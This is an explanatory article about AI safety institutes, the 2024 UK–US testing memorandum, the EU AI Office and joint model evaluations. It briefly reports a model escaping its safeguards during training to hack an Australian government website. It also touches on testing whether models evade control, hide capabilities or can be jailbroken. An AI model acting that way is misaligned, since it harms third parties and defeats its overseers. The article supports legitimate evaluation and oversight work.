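# Bilateral agreements between AI safety institutes: the UK–US memorandum and the EU AI Office

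## What are AI safety institutes, and why do they need each other?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and study their risks. Britain and the United States created the first two around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and other countries, including Japan and Singapore, have since set up their own. Institutes have also signed bilateral agreements to share methods, findings and staff, beginning with a memorandum between Britain and the United States on 1 April 2024. The European Union's AI Office has overlapping tasks, but it is a regulator. It supervises companies under the EU AI Act, whereas the British and American institutes test models that companies choose to show them.

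### Evaluations and access before release

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Suppose a tester asks an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out many steps on its own using a web browser or other software, to book a flight. The easy way to score the agent is to check whether it booked the right ticket. But it could have made a huge mistake along the way, which a tester would notice only by reading the whole series of steps, as Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a news report of November 2026. For example, the agent might first have bought a ticket for the wrong day and left the customer to pay for both. A tester who checked only the final booking would pass this agent, even though one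 who scored the steps would fail it. Kapoor said there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even in cases this simple.

Government evaluations cover more serious risks. According to its *About* page, the British institute (UK AISI, formally the AI Security Institute since 2025) studies how much a model can help with cyber attacks, how well a developer's safeguards prevent misuse, whether a model could copy itself or evade control, and how people might use it to sway others' views. Some of these tests measure capabilities and others measure safeguards, and a model can do well on one kind and badly on the other. In cyber work, for instance, a tester may measure how far a model gets in an attack without safeguards, and separately how much effort a user needs to get the same help from a version that normally refuses.

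Pre-release access lets a government tester use a model before it is public, while the developer can still fix a weakness or postpone the launch. After release, anyone who finds a weakness can exploit it, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), people can copy the model and nobody can recall it. There is some evidence that early testing is useful. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article about the American institute under an earlier name, notes that the technical documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found.

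Governments also want a check that does not depend on the developer's word. The Associated Press makes a comparison with car safety, where a US federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. The United States has no equivalent for AI models, whose developers have made voluntary promises to share information. The developers' safeguards are also hardly good enough to trust without checking. In a November 2026 letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, UK AISI wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will suffice for much more capable systems.

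### The British, American and European bodies

The British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and founded the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) the same month. According to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial online reference, the United States announced its own institute at the summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The EU AI Office came slightly later. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief on how the Office and UK AISI might work together, traces it to a decision of the European Commission, the EU's executive, on 24 January 2024.

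Both national institutes have since changed their names. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the UK AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (ADS, *UK AI Security Institute established*, 2025). On 3 June 2025, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025) read this as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. By 12 October 2026, the American institute had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

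| | UK AISI | US institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | European Commission |
| Legal powers over developers | None; tests by consent | None; tests by voluntary agreement | Supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act and can investigate infringements |
| Size | More than 100 technical staff; £66 million a year before an increase announced in October 2026 | Less than a third of UK AISI's staff; $10 million a year from Congress | Technical unit not yet in place in March 2025 |
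| Names | AI Safety Institute (2023); AI Security Institute (February 2025) | US AI Safety Institute (2023); CAISI (June 2025); CAISSI (by October 2026) | European AI Office (since January 2024) |

Published comparisons of the British and American institutes' budgets disagree, mostly because they count American funding differently. The Associated Press counts the $10 million that Congress provides each year and puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer adds a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, to reach $15 million, and puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times that amount. The British figure is also about to grow, since HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises UK AISI an additional £120 million. On either count, the United States has a much smaller testing body than Britain despite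 being home to most of the leading developers, though Transformer also credits the American body with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

### Testing by consent and regulating by law

A safety institute that needs developers' consent to test their models sees only what they agree to show it, and it can give advice but not orders. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the leading companies is legally required to listen to the American institute. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department cited national security and made Anthropic block users abroad from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's most capable models, as Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports. The institute is part of that department and seems to have tested the technology only days earlier. Yet by Transformer's account, its evaluations had little influence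 on the outcome, which officials and business leaders close to the president settled among themselves.

UK AISI has no regulatory powers either. Its influence comes from its place inside government, where it contributes to the work of regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Such influence can be considerable, but it depends on ministers continuing to want the institute's advice and companies continuing to give it access.

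The EU AI Office is a regulator. Thurnherr and colleagues list two functions that it has and UK AISI lacks, namely monitoring how companies apply the rules and investigating possible infringements. A company can legally refuse a voluntary test by the UK or US institute, but it cannot opt out of the EU AI Act if it offers its models in the EU. The Office had less technical experience, however. When Thurnherr and colleagues wrote in March 2025, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models, while the Office had carried out no technical evaluations and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser. Its position may well have changed since, but the comparison shows why a regulator might want to learn from an institute that tests models.

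The same difference can make a tester wary, because a company that lends a model voluntarily may be less forthcoming if it expects the findings to reach an authority that can act against it. A further complication is that the American institute's formal tasks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Officials in Washington could easily apply that description to parts of the EU AI Act.

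### Memoranda, developer agreements and treaties

Governments usually record cooperation between institutes in a memorandum of understanding (MoU), a written statement of what the parties intend to do. The UK–US document of April 2024 is an MoU that provides for shared research and model testing. An MoU is normally not legally binding, so a party that does less than it promised may damage the relationship but cannot be taken to court. Officials can conclude an MoU faster than a treaty because it does not need the ratification that treaties commonly require, and they can adjust the work as the technology changes.

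A developer agreement is a voluntary agreement between an institute and an AI company that sets the terms on which the institute may use the company's models. OpenAI and Anthropic have had relationships with the American institute since the Biden administration, and in May 2026 the institute announced work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some agreements with companies are also called memorandums, which can be confusing. The AI Security Institute, for example, has a "research MOU" with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but this creates no relationship between Britain and the United States. A memorandum between the two governments does not oblige any company to hand over a model, and an institute that has obtained a model under a developer agreement may still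 need the company's permission to share its findings.

A treaty is an agreement governed by international law that binds those who have formally consented to it. Britain and the EU have both signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which Thurnherr and colleagues cite as common ground between them. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU and with a wider membership.) To decide whether a document is a treaty, lawyers look at whether the parties meant to take on legal obligations, which the wording usually makes plain. The document's title does not settle the question. Agreements between institutes to test models or exchange staff have generally been non-binding.

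### Why one institute is not enough

Most of the models that governments want to test come from a handful of American companies. This dependence is uncomfortable for other governments, and the order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed that the US government can restrict foreign access to a model regardless of what the company wants. An American partner institute does not own the models and cannot hand them over, but it can plan a joint test with the developer's consent or explain how it tested a model that its partner has not yet seen.

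Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in the summer of 2026, beat the best American models at some tasks, though Moonshot said it trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months. Any institute can download open-weight models, and the American institute has published an assessment of GLM-5.2. The case for help from an ally is therefore strongest for closed American models before their release.

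An AI model can cause harm outside the country that developed it. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* recounts how it emerged in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. Australia had no part in developing the model, and the breach happened before there was any release to test for. The following month, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. In such cases, it would be valuable for one institute to warn another, provided it knew of the danger and was free to share it.

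Skilled testers are scarce as well. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that the experts government needs for this work can easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He hoped to attract them for temporary "tours of duty". Smaller countries face the same competition with less money. Institutes can lend each other staff, and Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that UK AISI and the EU AI Office jointly fund researchers who would rotate between them. In November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*.

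Because testers are scarce, two institutes waste effort if they unknowingly build the same test. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that institutes agree on who evaluates which systems and specialise where they are strongest. They would keep some repetition, since a second, independent reading of a result is useful when the method is uncertain. They would also have institutes do some work separately, such as pre-release tests on sensitive threats to national security, because each additional person with the information makes a leak more likely.

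Making results comparable is harder than dividing up the work. In the flight example, one institute might report that an agent passed and another that it failed, even though neither made an error. If they had tested two different agents, a reader could not tell whether the agents performed differently or were only scored differently. Before institutes can rely on each other's results, they have to agree on the task, the software and tools the model may use, the number of attempts it gets, and what counts as success.

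## What does the 2024 UK–US memorandum say?

The UK–US memorandum addresses the problem of comparable results. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, signed it in Washington on 1 April 2024. The two governments had already announced around the time of the Bletchley summit that their institutes would cooperate, and Donelan told TIME that the new document "puts meat on the bones". The British institute was already testing models, but Computing's *UK and USA sign joint agreement on AI safety* described the American one as "not operational yet".

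### The published summary

Neither government seems to have published the memorandum, so readers have to rely on the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a short note that "summarises key elements" of the text. The note's web page has no other documents and shows no update since 2 April 2024. The US Department of Commerce's press release, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, is almost identical to the British one and does not include the text either.

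Withholding such a text is normal in Britain. The Inner Temple Library, a law library in London, notes that Britain neither publishes MoUs nor registers them with the United Nations. In *Treaties*, a written answer for the Foreign Office, Baroness Chapman (2026) explained that ministers treat MoUs like other expressions of policy. The rule that treaties must be put before Parliament does not apply to MoUs, and ministers may keep one confidential if its content is sensitive or the other signatory wishes it. A month later, in a further answer also titled *Treaties*, Malhotra (2026) added that the Foreign Office does not keep a central list of MoUs. When Britain signed an MoU with Australia in 2026, the public again received a summary, the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). But governments can publish these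 texts when they want to. The White House published the text of a 2025 technology deal between Britain and the United States as *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*.

American law is stricter about disclosure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, Congress in 2022 required the secretary of state to send it the text of "qualifying non-binding instruments" as well as binding agreements, and required the State Department to publish much of this material. Those rules were in force when Raimondo signed the memorandum, but they do not cover every non-binding document and may not have covered this one.

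Without the memorandum's text, it is unclear whether the institutes agreed to share access to models. *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, a one-sentence notice by the UK's AI Safety Institute, describes an agreement to "share model access", but the published summary does not mention this. Either the governments left a provision on access out of the summary, or the notice overstates the agreement. Overstatement seems more likely, because an institute cannot simply pass on access that a company has granted to it alone.

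### What the institutes intend to do together

The institutes' general aim is an "interoperable programme of work", meaning research and tests that one institute can build and the other can use without rebuilding them. This requires a shared approach to evaluations, which the governments divide into methodologies, infrastructures and processes. Methodologies include the tasks that a tester sets and the rules for scoring them. Infrastructure is the software and computers that run the tests, such as a sealed-off practice network where a model can attempt a break-in without harming anyone. Processes are the steps around the test, such as how an institute stores a model it has borrowed and when it warns the developer of a weakness.

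The institutes also intend to carry out at least one joint testing exercise on a "publicly accessible" model. Staff would choose the model, decide whether to divide up the tests or both run the same ones, and compare their results before writing anything up. A public model is easier to test than an unreleased one because no developer has to provide early access and the testers have no launch to keep secret. The summary does not mention testing before release. The joint exercise is the only item that specifies a number, so an outsider could tell whether the institutes had done it. They published joint tests later that year.

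The item on joint technical research is less specific. An evaluation shows how a particular model behaves, whereas researchers might study why safeguards fail, or how a tester can tell that a model is hiding what it can do. They would collaborate by reading each other's drafts, repeating each other's experiments and writing papers together. The governments give two purposes for this work. The first is to add to scientific knowledge of frontier models, meaning the most advanced models of the day. The second is "sociotechnical policy alignment", which probably means drawing similar policy conclusions from evidence about the technology and the people who use it.

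The institutes intend only to "explore" staff exchanges. A British researcher might, for example, spend six months at the American institute, but officials would first have to settle her pay, her security clearance and which developers' secrets she could see. The institutes could consider such exchanges, decide against them and still have done everything the summary mentions. The opening lines of the press release are more definite, describing "expert personnel exchanges" as one of the ways the institutes would develop shared capabilities.

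Finally, the institutes intend to share information "across the breadth of their activities". In practice this could mean a weekly call, a folder of test results or an urgent warning that a model has done something alarming. This may be the most useful item for an institute with few staff, which could learn from the other institute's failed experiments without repeating them.

### Other countries and international standards

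The two governments also "remain committed" to developing similar collaborations with other countries. For the institutes' staff, this means explaining their methods to new teams and helping to draft similar documents. In her speech at the signing, *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, Raimondo predicted a global network of "numerous linkages" between government-backed scientific institutions, which might include bodies other than safety institutes. The UK government had already announced a testing partnership with Singapore when it launched its institute in November 2023, and its *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) followed seven weeks after the memorandum.

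As part of this effort, the governments intend to work with others on international standards for safety testing and for the development, deployment and use of frontier models. A testing standard is an agreed written procedure, detailed enough for a stranger to follow and get the same result. Institute staff would have to turn tests that work in their own laboratories into such procedures, then defend the wording in committees. NIST, the American institute's parent agency, has long experience of this work. But standards are slow to write, and the institutes may need to rewrite their tests every few months as models improve.

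### What the wording leaves open

As is usual in an MoU, none of this wording creates a legal duty. Treaties normally use "shall" rather than "intend to". The strongest word in the summary is "committed", which the governments use for future partnerships with other countries, without naming a country or a date. The unpublished text could contain firmer language, but that would be surprising in an MoU.

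The limits on information sharing probably matter more in practice than the choice of verbs. The institutes intend to share "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Laws can keep classified material or a company's trade secrets inside one country, and "contracts" includes the agreements with developers. Suppose a company gives UK AISI access to an unreleased model on condition that the institute shows the results to nobody else. If the testers find that the model gives real help with building a weapon, they cannot tell their American colleagues without the company's permission. They could still share the test, which is their own work, and the Americans could run it if the company gave them access too.

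The restriction helps keep developers willing to lend their models, but it also lets them decide how much of the most valuable information the UK and US share.

The summary also gives neither institute a right to test any model. It provides no money for the joint work, so each institute presumably pays from its own budget. TIME reported that Britain had committed £100 million to its institute and the United States $10 million. Donelan rejected the suggestion that the United States was contributing too little, arguing that the American institute could also draw on experts elsewhere in government.

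The governments announced no deadlines either, although Donelan told Reuters that "time is of the essence" because much more capable models were about to come out. They do not say how they would settle disputes, such as whether a shared result is sound enough to act on. They also do not promise to publish anything, so the institutes could complete a joint test and keep the findings to themselves. The full memorandum may well cover some of these points, since MoUs often include short clauses on costs and disagreements. It is much less likely to include a right of access to companies' models, because both institutes depended on the companies' consent.

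### How ministers explained it

Donelan informed the House of Commons of the memorandum in a written statement on 16 April 2024, two weeks after the signing (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024). She repeated the institutes' five planned activities almost word for word, including the reference to contracts, which she did not explain. She went further than the summary on standards, saying that the institutes "will work together to develop international standards", whereas in the summary the governments only intend to work on them with others. She also said that the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches, and that international cooperation would continue at the Seoul summit the following month.

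The ministers emphasised urgency and the division of labour when they spoke to journalists. In a joint interview for Reuters' *US, Britain announce partnership on AI safety, testing* (2024), Donelan spoke of "dividing and conquering and really specializing", and Raimondo said she was especially concerned about the use of AI in bioterrorism or a nuclear war simulation. The institutes could specialise and still share an approach if they divided up the subjects but used the same methods. With different methods, each would have to trust results that it could not check. Donelan also told TIME that the Americans could "lean on us a little bit" while they set up their institute.

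Donelan did not present the memorandum as a step towards regulation. She told TIME that it would not be right "to rush to legislate" and that Britain differed from the EU on this. Peter Kyle, then her Labour counterpart, wanted a law that would make companies share their safety test results with the government.

Some press reports compared the partnership to that between Britain's GCHQ and the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercept communications for their governments. The comparison seems to come from a Financial Times article by Madhumita Murgia, which did not attribute it to anyone. SiliconANGLE's *US and UK governments agree deal to collaborate on AI safety testing* (2024) then reported it as something Donelan had told the newspaper. Computing repeated it without a source and added that the intelligence partnership "pre-dates World War II", although the United States only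 created the NSA in 1952.

The comparison with GCHQ and the NSA does not appear in the published summary, the press releases, Raimondo's prepared speech or Donelan's statement to Parliament. An official may have suggested it to the Financial Times, but there is no good evidence that anyone based the memorandum on the agencies' relationship. The likeness is limited in any case, because GCHQ and the NSA collect their own intelligence and can largely decide between themselves what to exchange, while the institutes test models that belong to companies.

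### What supporters and critics said

Supporters mostly welcomed having an agreement at all. The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on the April 2024 US-UK AI Safety Agreement* (2024) called it groundbreaking. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Washington advocacy group, said governments had a responsibility to ensure rigorous testing before deployment, though the published summary requires no such testing. In *The UK and US Announce a Partnership to Safety Test AI* (2024), techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, found it reassuring that both sides of the Atlantic would work "from a similar base". Nigel Shadbolt, a professor at Oxford, told the BBC's *AI Safety* that fears of existential risk were "sometimes a bit overblown", but he too supported research into the dangers.

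Others thought the agreement vague or insufficient. Nover wrote in *The US, UK forge truce on AI* that the two countries "haven't divulged how exactly they'll cooperate". The BBC pointed out that AI firms in Britain and the United States were "mostly regulating themselves", and that regulators had not demanded information the firms were unwilling to share, such as their training data. Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that the initiative was a good start but that "not enough is being done" while companies raced to build better models. These objections are fair, but a memorandum between two testing bodies could not have addressed most of them. Making companies hand over information would have required legislation, which Donelan had ruled out for the time being.

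Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the software company Iris.ai, told ITPro (*US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*) that efforts such as the memorandum had to include more voices, "particularly those in Europe". She warned in Science|Business that regions might otherwise end up with fragmented approaches. The European Commission was less concerned, and its spokesperson welcomed cooperation among democracies and said the Commission would set out its own plans with the American institute later that week.

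There were also complaints about which risks the institutes would study. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reposted the TIME article by Henshall (2024) as *US and UK jointly commit to safety testing AI models*, adding in the headline that the commitment came "without explicit mention of human rights". According to ITPro, critics of the British government feared that it was neglecting immediate harms in favour of distant ones. In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, argued in *Safety first?* that UK AISI's approach was so far failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe, and called for more attention to specific contexts. If it was right, the Americans could easily have copied the same weakness under a shared approach, because they were about to build their institute with British methods as a guide.

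## What have the British and American institutes tested together?

The British and American institutes have published three joint evaluations, going by the list of posts on UK AISI's *Blog*, which runs to late October 2026. In late 2024 they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. In July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that the public could already use. Each institute has also tested models on its own, and in 2025 both worked with Anthropic and OpenAI under separate agreements.

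The two institutes were exchanging results before they ran any joint tests. In June 2024, less than three months after the memorandum, UK AISI tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet shortly before its release and shared the results with the American institute. Anthropic disclosed this in its model card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, so it presumably agreed to the sharing. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that quotes the card, suggests that UK AISI had only shallow access to the model, because Anthropic would probably have mentioned anything deeper.

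### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic gave both institutes, then called US AISI and UK AISI, a limited period of access to the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it on 22 October 2024. The institutes shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the launch and published a technical report on 19 November. The report covered four domains: biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

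US AISI and UK AISI each ran their own tests, so the work was less joint than the title suggests, but they worked together on improving their methods and interpreting the findings. They called the tests "separate but complementary" in their shorter summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The regulatory news service MLex put "joint" in inverted commas in its headline, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), and described the work as parallel testing.

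| Domain | American institute | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,166 multiple-choice questions about laboratory research | Did not publish its findings |
| Cyber | 40 public challenges | 47 challenges, 32 of them private |
| Software and AI development | 9 machine-learning tasks | 14 groups of tasks in software, machine learning and general reasoning |
| Safeguards | Publicly known ways around the safeguards | Public and privately developed ways around the safeguards |

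In many of these tests the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task and the available tools, used a sealed-off virtual computer to run whatever command the model proposed, and sent back the result. This continued until the model finished or ran out of steps. Before the full tests, staff practised on a separate set of tasks and checked the results for faults in their own set-up, such as a confusing instruction. For comparison, they also tested up to three models that were already public: the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o.

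The cyber challenges were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model had to find a string of text hidden in a target system. Each model had ten attempts at every task, and the main score was the share of tasks it solved at least once. UK AISI's specialists graded the British tasks by the skill a person would need. The upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 tasks at the level of a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with no security background, compared with 82% for the earlier Sonnet. At the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience, it solved 36% of 14 tasks, compared with 29%, a difference of one task. British testers also tried giving the model hints or correcting its course on three tasks it had failed, but it still could not complete any of them.

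The American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional competitions. The upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5% of them and the best reference model solved 35%, again a difference of one task. When the institute counted single attempts, the upgraded Sonnet averaged 26.5% ± 6.6 and o1-preview 25.8% ± 6.5. The ± figures are standard errors, which here mostly measure how much a score might have changed with a different selection of tasks. The institute concluded that any difference between the upgraded Sonnet and the best reference models was smaller than the measurement error.

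To test software and AI development, the American institute asked each model to improve a machine-learning system and scored the results on a scale where 0% is the starting solution and 100% the best human result. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57.3% ± 7.3, compared with 46.2% ± 5.3 for its predecessor. The institute did not consider this improvement statistically significant. In UK AISI's tests, the upgraded Sonnet succeeded on 66% of attempts at software engineering tasks, compared with 64% for the earlier version. In general reasoning, it scored 47%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o.

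The biology results are harder to interpret because only the American institute's findings are public. The upgraded Sonnet did worse than human experts on questions about cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it could use specialist software. These questions concerned ordinary research, and the American institute did not test knowledge of biological weapons. The institutes gave no reason for withholding the British findings, though biology results can be sensitive.

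Both institutes found that users could get past the model's built-in safeguards, the Americans in most cases and the British routinely. Researchers had already found the same weakness in other companies' models. The institutes noted that developers have other ways to prevent misuse, which these tests did not measure.

The institutes stated that nobody should read the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe or appropriate to release. They had only a short time with the model, and the public would have much longer to discover what it could do. The testers had tuned their agents mainly for Claude, so the comparison with OpenAI's models was uneven. UK AISI also admitted that in its software tests it had run some tasks too few times and may have counted technical faults as failures by the model.

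### OpenAI's o1

The institutes published their evaluation of o1 on 18 December 2024, thirteen days after OpenAI released the model. They had again given OpenAI their initial findings before the launch. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentioned that both institutes had tested a version of o1 but left out the results, so customers who read it at launch could not learn what the institutes had found.

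This time US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested the model's cyber, biological, and software and AI development capabilities, but not its safeguards, possibly because the version they received lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release. That version also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. Both institutes adapted their agents to help it recover from such errors, and they warned that a version with better tool use might score higher. They used the same reference models as before, plus the upgraded Sonnet.

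Other US agencies helped the American institute. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the official summary by US AISI and UK AISI, reports that specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the cyber tests and commented on how realistic the tasks were, while the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security assisted with biology. Donelan had predicted this kind of support when she defended the American institute's small budget.

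On Cybench, o1 solved 45.0% ± 8.0 of the challenges, compared with 35.0% ± 7.6 for the best reference models. It solved three cryptography tasks that no other model solved. In the British cyber tests, it did worse than the upgraded Sonnet. In the other domains, o1 mostly performed like the models already on the market. It averaged 47.7% ± 4.0 on the American machine-learning tasks, compared with 48.7% ± 6.9 for o1-preview. In UK AISI's tests, it scored 57% on general reasoning, compared with o1-preview's 58%, but only 50% on software engineering, compared with 67% for the upgraded Sonnet.

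In biology, the American institute tested whether the multiple-choice format inflated the models' scores, since a model might eliminate wrong options without knowing the right one. Staff rewrote 200 questions so that the models had to supply the answer, and scores generally fell. Strict marking caused part of the drop, because many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379. UK AISI again did not publish its biology findings.

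All these scores are now out of date. By July 2026, the strongest American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated company network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

### Why the cyber scores point in different directions

The o1 report has the clearest case of the two institutes testing the same domain and apparently reaching different results. O1 did better than the upgraded Sonnet in the American tests but worse in the British ones.

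| Cyber tests, tasks solved within ten attempts | o1 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| American institute: Cybench, 40 tasks | 45.0% ± 8.0 | 35.0% ± 7.6 |
| UK AISI: technical non-expert tasks | 79% | 90% |
| UK AISI: 13 cybersecurity apprentice tasks | 36% | 46% |

(The figure of 36% is uncertain. US AISI and UK AISI give 46% in the opening findings of the technical report and 36% in the detailed results. They repeat 36% in the official summary, so it is probably the intended figure, although no whole number of solved tasks out of 13 gives exactly 36%.)

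The percentage differences between the models reflect small numbers of tasks. On Cybench, o1 solved 18 tasks and the upgraded Sonnet solved 14. If the British set still had 29 non-expert tasks, as it had a month earlier, o1 solved 23 of them and Sonnet 26. Solving one more apprentice task would raise a model's score in that category by nearly eight percentage points. UK AISI considered o1 within the margin of error of the best reference models at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities.

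The American result is a little stronger than the overlapping error margins suggest, because both models attempted the same 40 tasks and o1 solved every task Sonnet solved. But three of o1's four additional successes were in cryptography, which is not among the nine skills UK AISI uses to classify its challenges. A set of tasks with less cryptography would have given o1 less of an advantage. o1 may have been better at cryptography while Sonnet was as good or better at most other things.

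One institute's agent design may also have suited o1 better than the other's. A model that struggles with tools depends heavily on how well the testers' software catches its mistakes, and the institutes warned that their error margins did not include the effect of using a different agent design.

Each institute's own scores also changed between the two reports. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57.3% on the American machine-learning tasks in November and 48.6% in December. Between the reports, the American institute changed the time and step limits and doubled the number of attempts, and the December average covers eight tasks instead of nine. The November test also used a pre-release version of Sonnet. On the British apprentice tasks, Sonnet scored 36% on 14 tasks in November and 46% on 13 in December. Because each institute's own results varied by about ten points, gaps of that size between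 the two institutes, which used different tasks, are not good evidence that they disagreed.

The two institutes could find a real disagreement only by running the same test on the same version of a model and getting results too far apart to be chance. In the published cyber tests, neither institute ran the other's tasks. They covered more ground this way than they would have with duplicate tests, which is useful when access is brief, but neither could check the other's scores.

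### Inspect, the shared software

The institutes came closer to a common approach in their software. On 21 April 2024, three weeks after the memorandum was signed, UK AISI released Inspect, its framework for evaluating language models, as open source. Inspect handles the routine parts of a test, such as sending prompts, giving the model tools, running multi-turn conversations, and having another model grade the answers, so testers can concentrate on writing good tasks.

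The American institute used Inspect to run Cybench and its machine-learning tasks in the two 2024 evaluations. Other researchers had written these benchmarks with their own code, so staff had to adapt them and also fixed some bugs. Once a test runs in Inspect, a British colleague can in principle repeat it without rebuilding it, which is roughly what the governments meant by an "interoperable programme of work".

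The memorandum may not be why the American institute adopted Inspect, since anyone can download the software for free. UK AISI has kept adding to it for the whole field, releasing dozens of ready-made evaluations in November 2024 and a toolkit for running agents in sealed-off environments in August 2025. Sharing software also doesn't settle the harder choices, as the o1 results show, because each institute still chooses its own tasks and sets its own limits on attempts.

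### Separate work with the same companies

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work with UK AISI and its American counterpart, by then called CAISI. UK AISI praised its "successful collaboration with CAISI" and the companies in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. But the companies' accounts mostly describe each institute working separately with the developer.

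Both institutes tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that each institute evaluated several versions of the system under their "respective agreements", on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. Anthropic used the weaknesses they found to improve the system. The tests were parallel, and Anthropic's wording does not suggest that the institutes planned them as a single exercise.

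The institutes worked on different problems with OpenAI. CAISI worked on the security of AI agents, where new kinds of attack on models overlap with traditional cybersecurity. UK AISI began testing safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI described the British work as a continuing collaboration not tied to any one launch. This division of work is sensible and resembles the specialisation that Donelan had hoped for, but it is unclear whether the institutes agreed on it between themselves or OpenAI approached each about a different subject.

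By this time the institutes had much deeper access. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the companies let government researchers use their models, classifiers and training data. UK AISI also mentioned non-public tools and details of how the safeguards worked. In 2024 the institutes had tested a nearly finished model for a limited time, whereas now they could help developers repair a defence over several rounds.

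The institutes have also done a lot of testing separately. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time but behind the leading American ones. UK AISI published its own cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. Both institutes have published assessments of the open-weight model GLM-5.2, but these were not necessarily a joint test, since UK AISI's was part of a British comparison of open and closed models.

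Britain's access to unreleased models still depends on the companies, whatever the two governments have agreed. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

### Kimi K3

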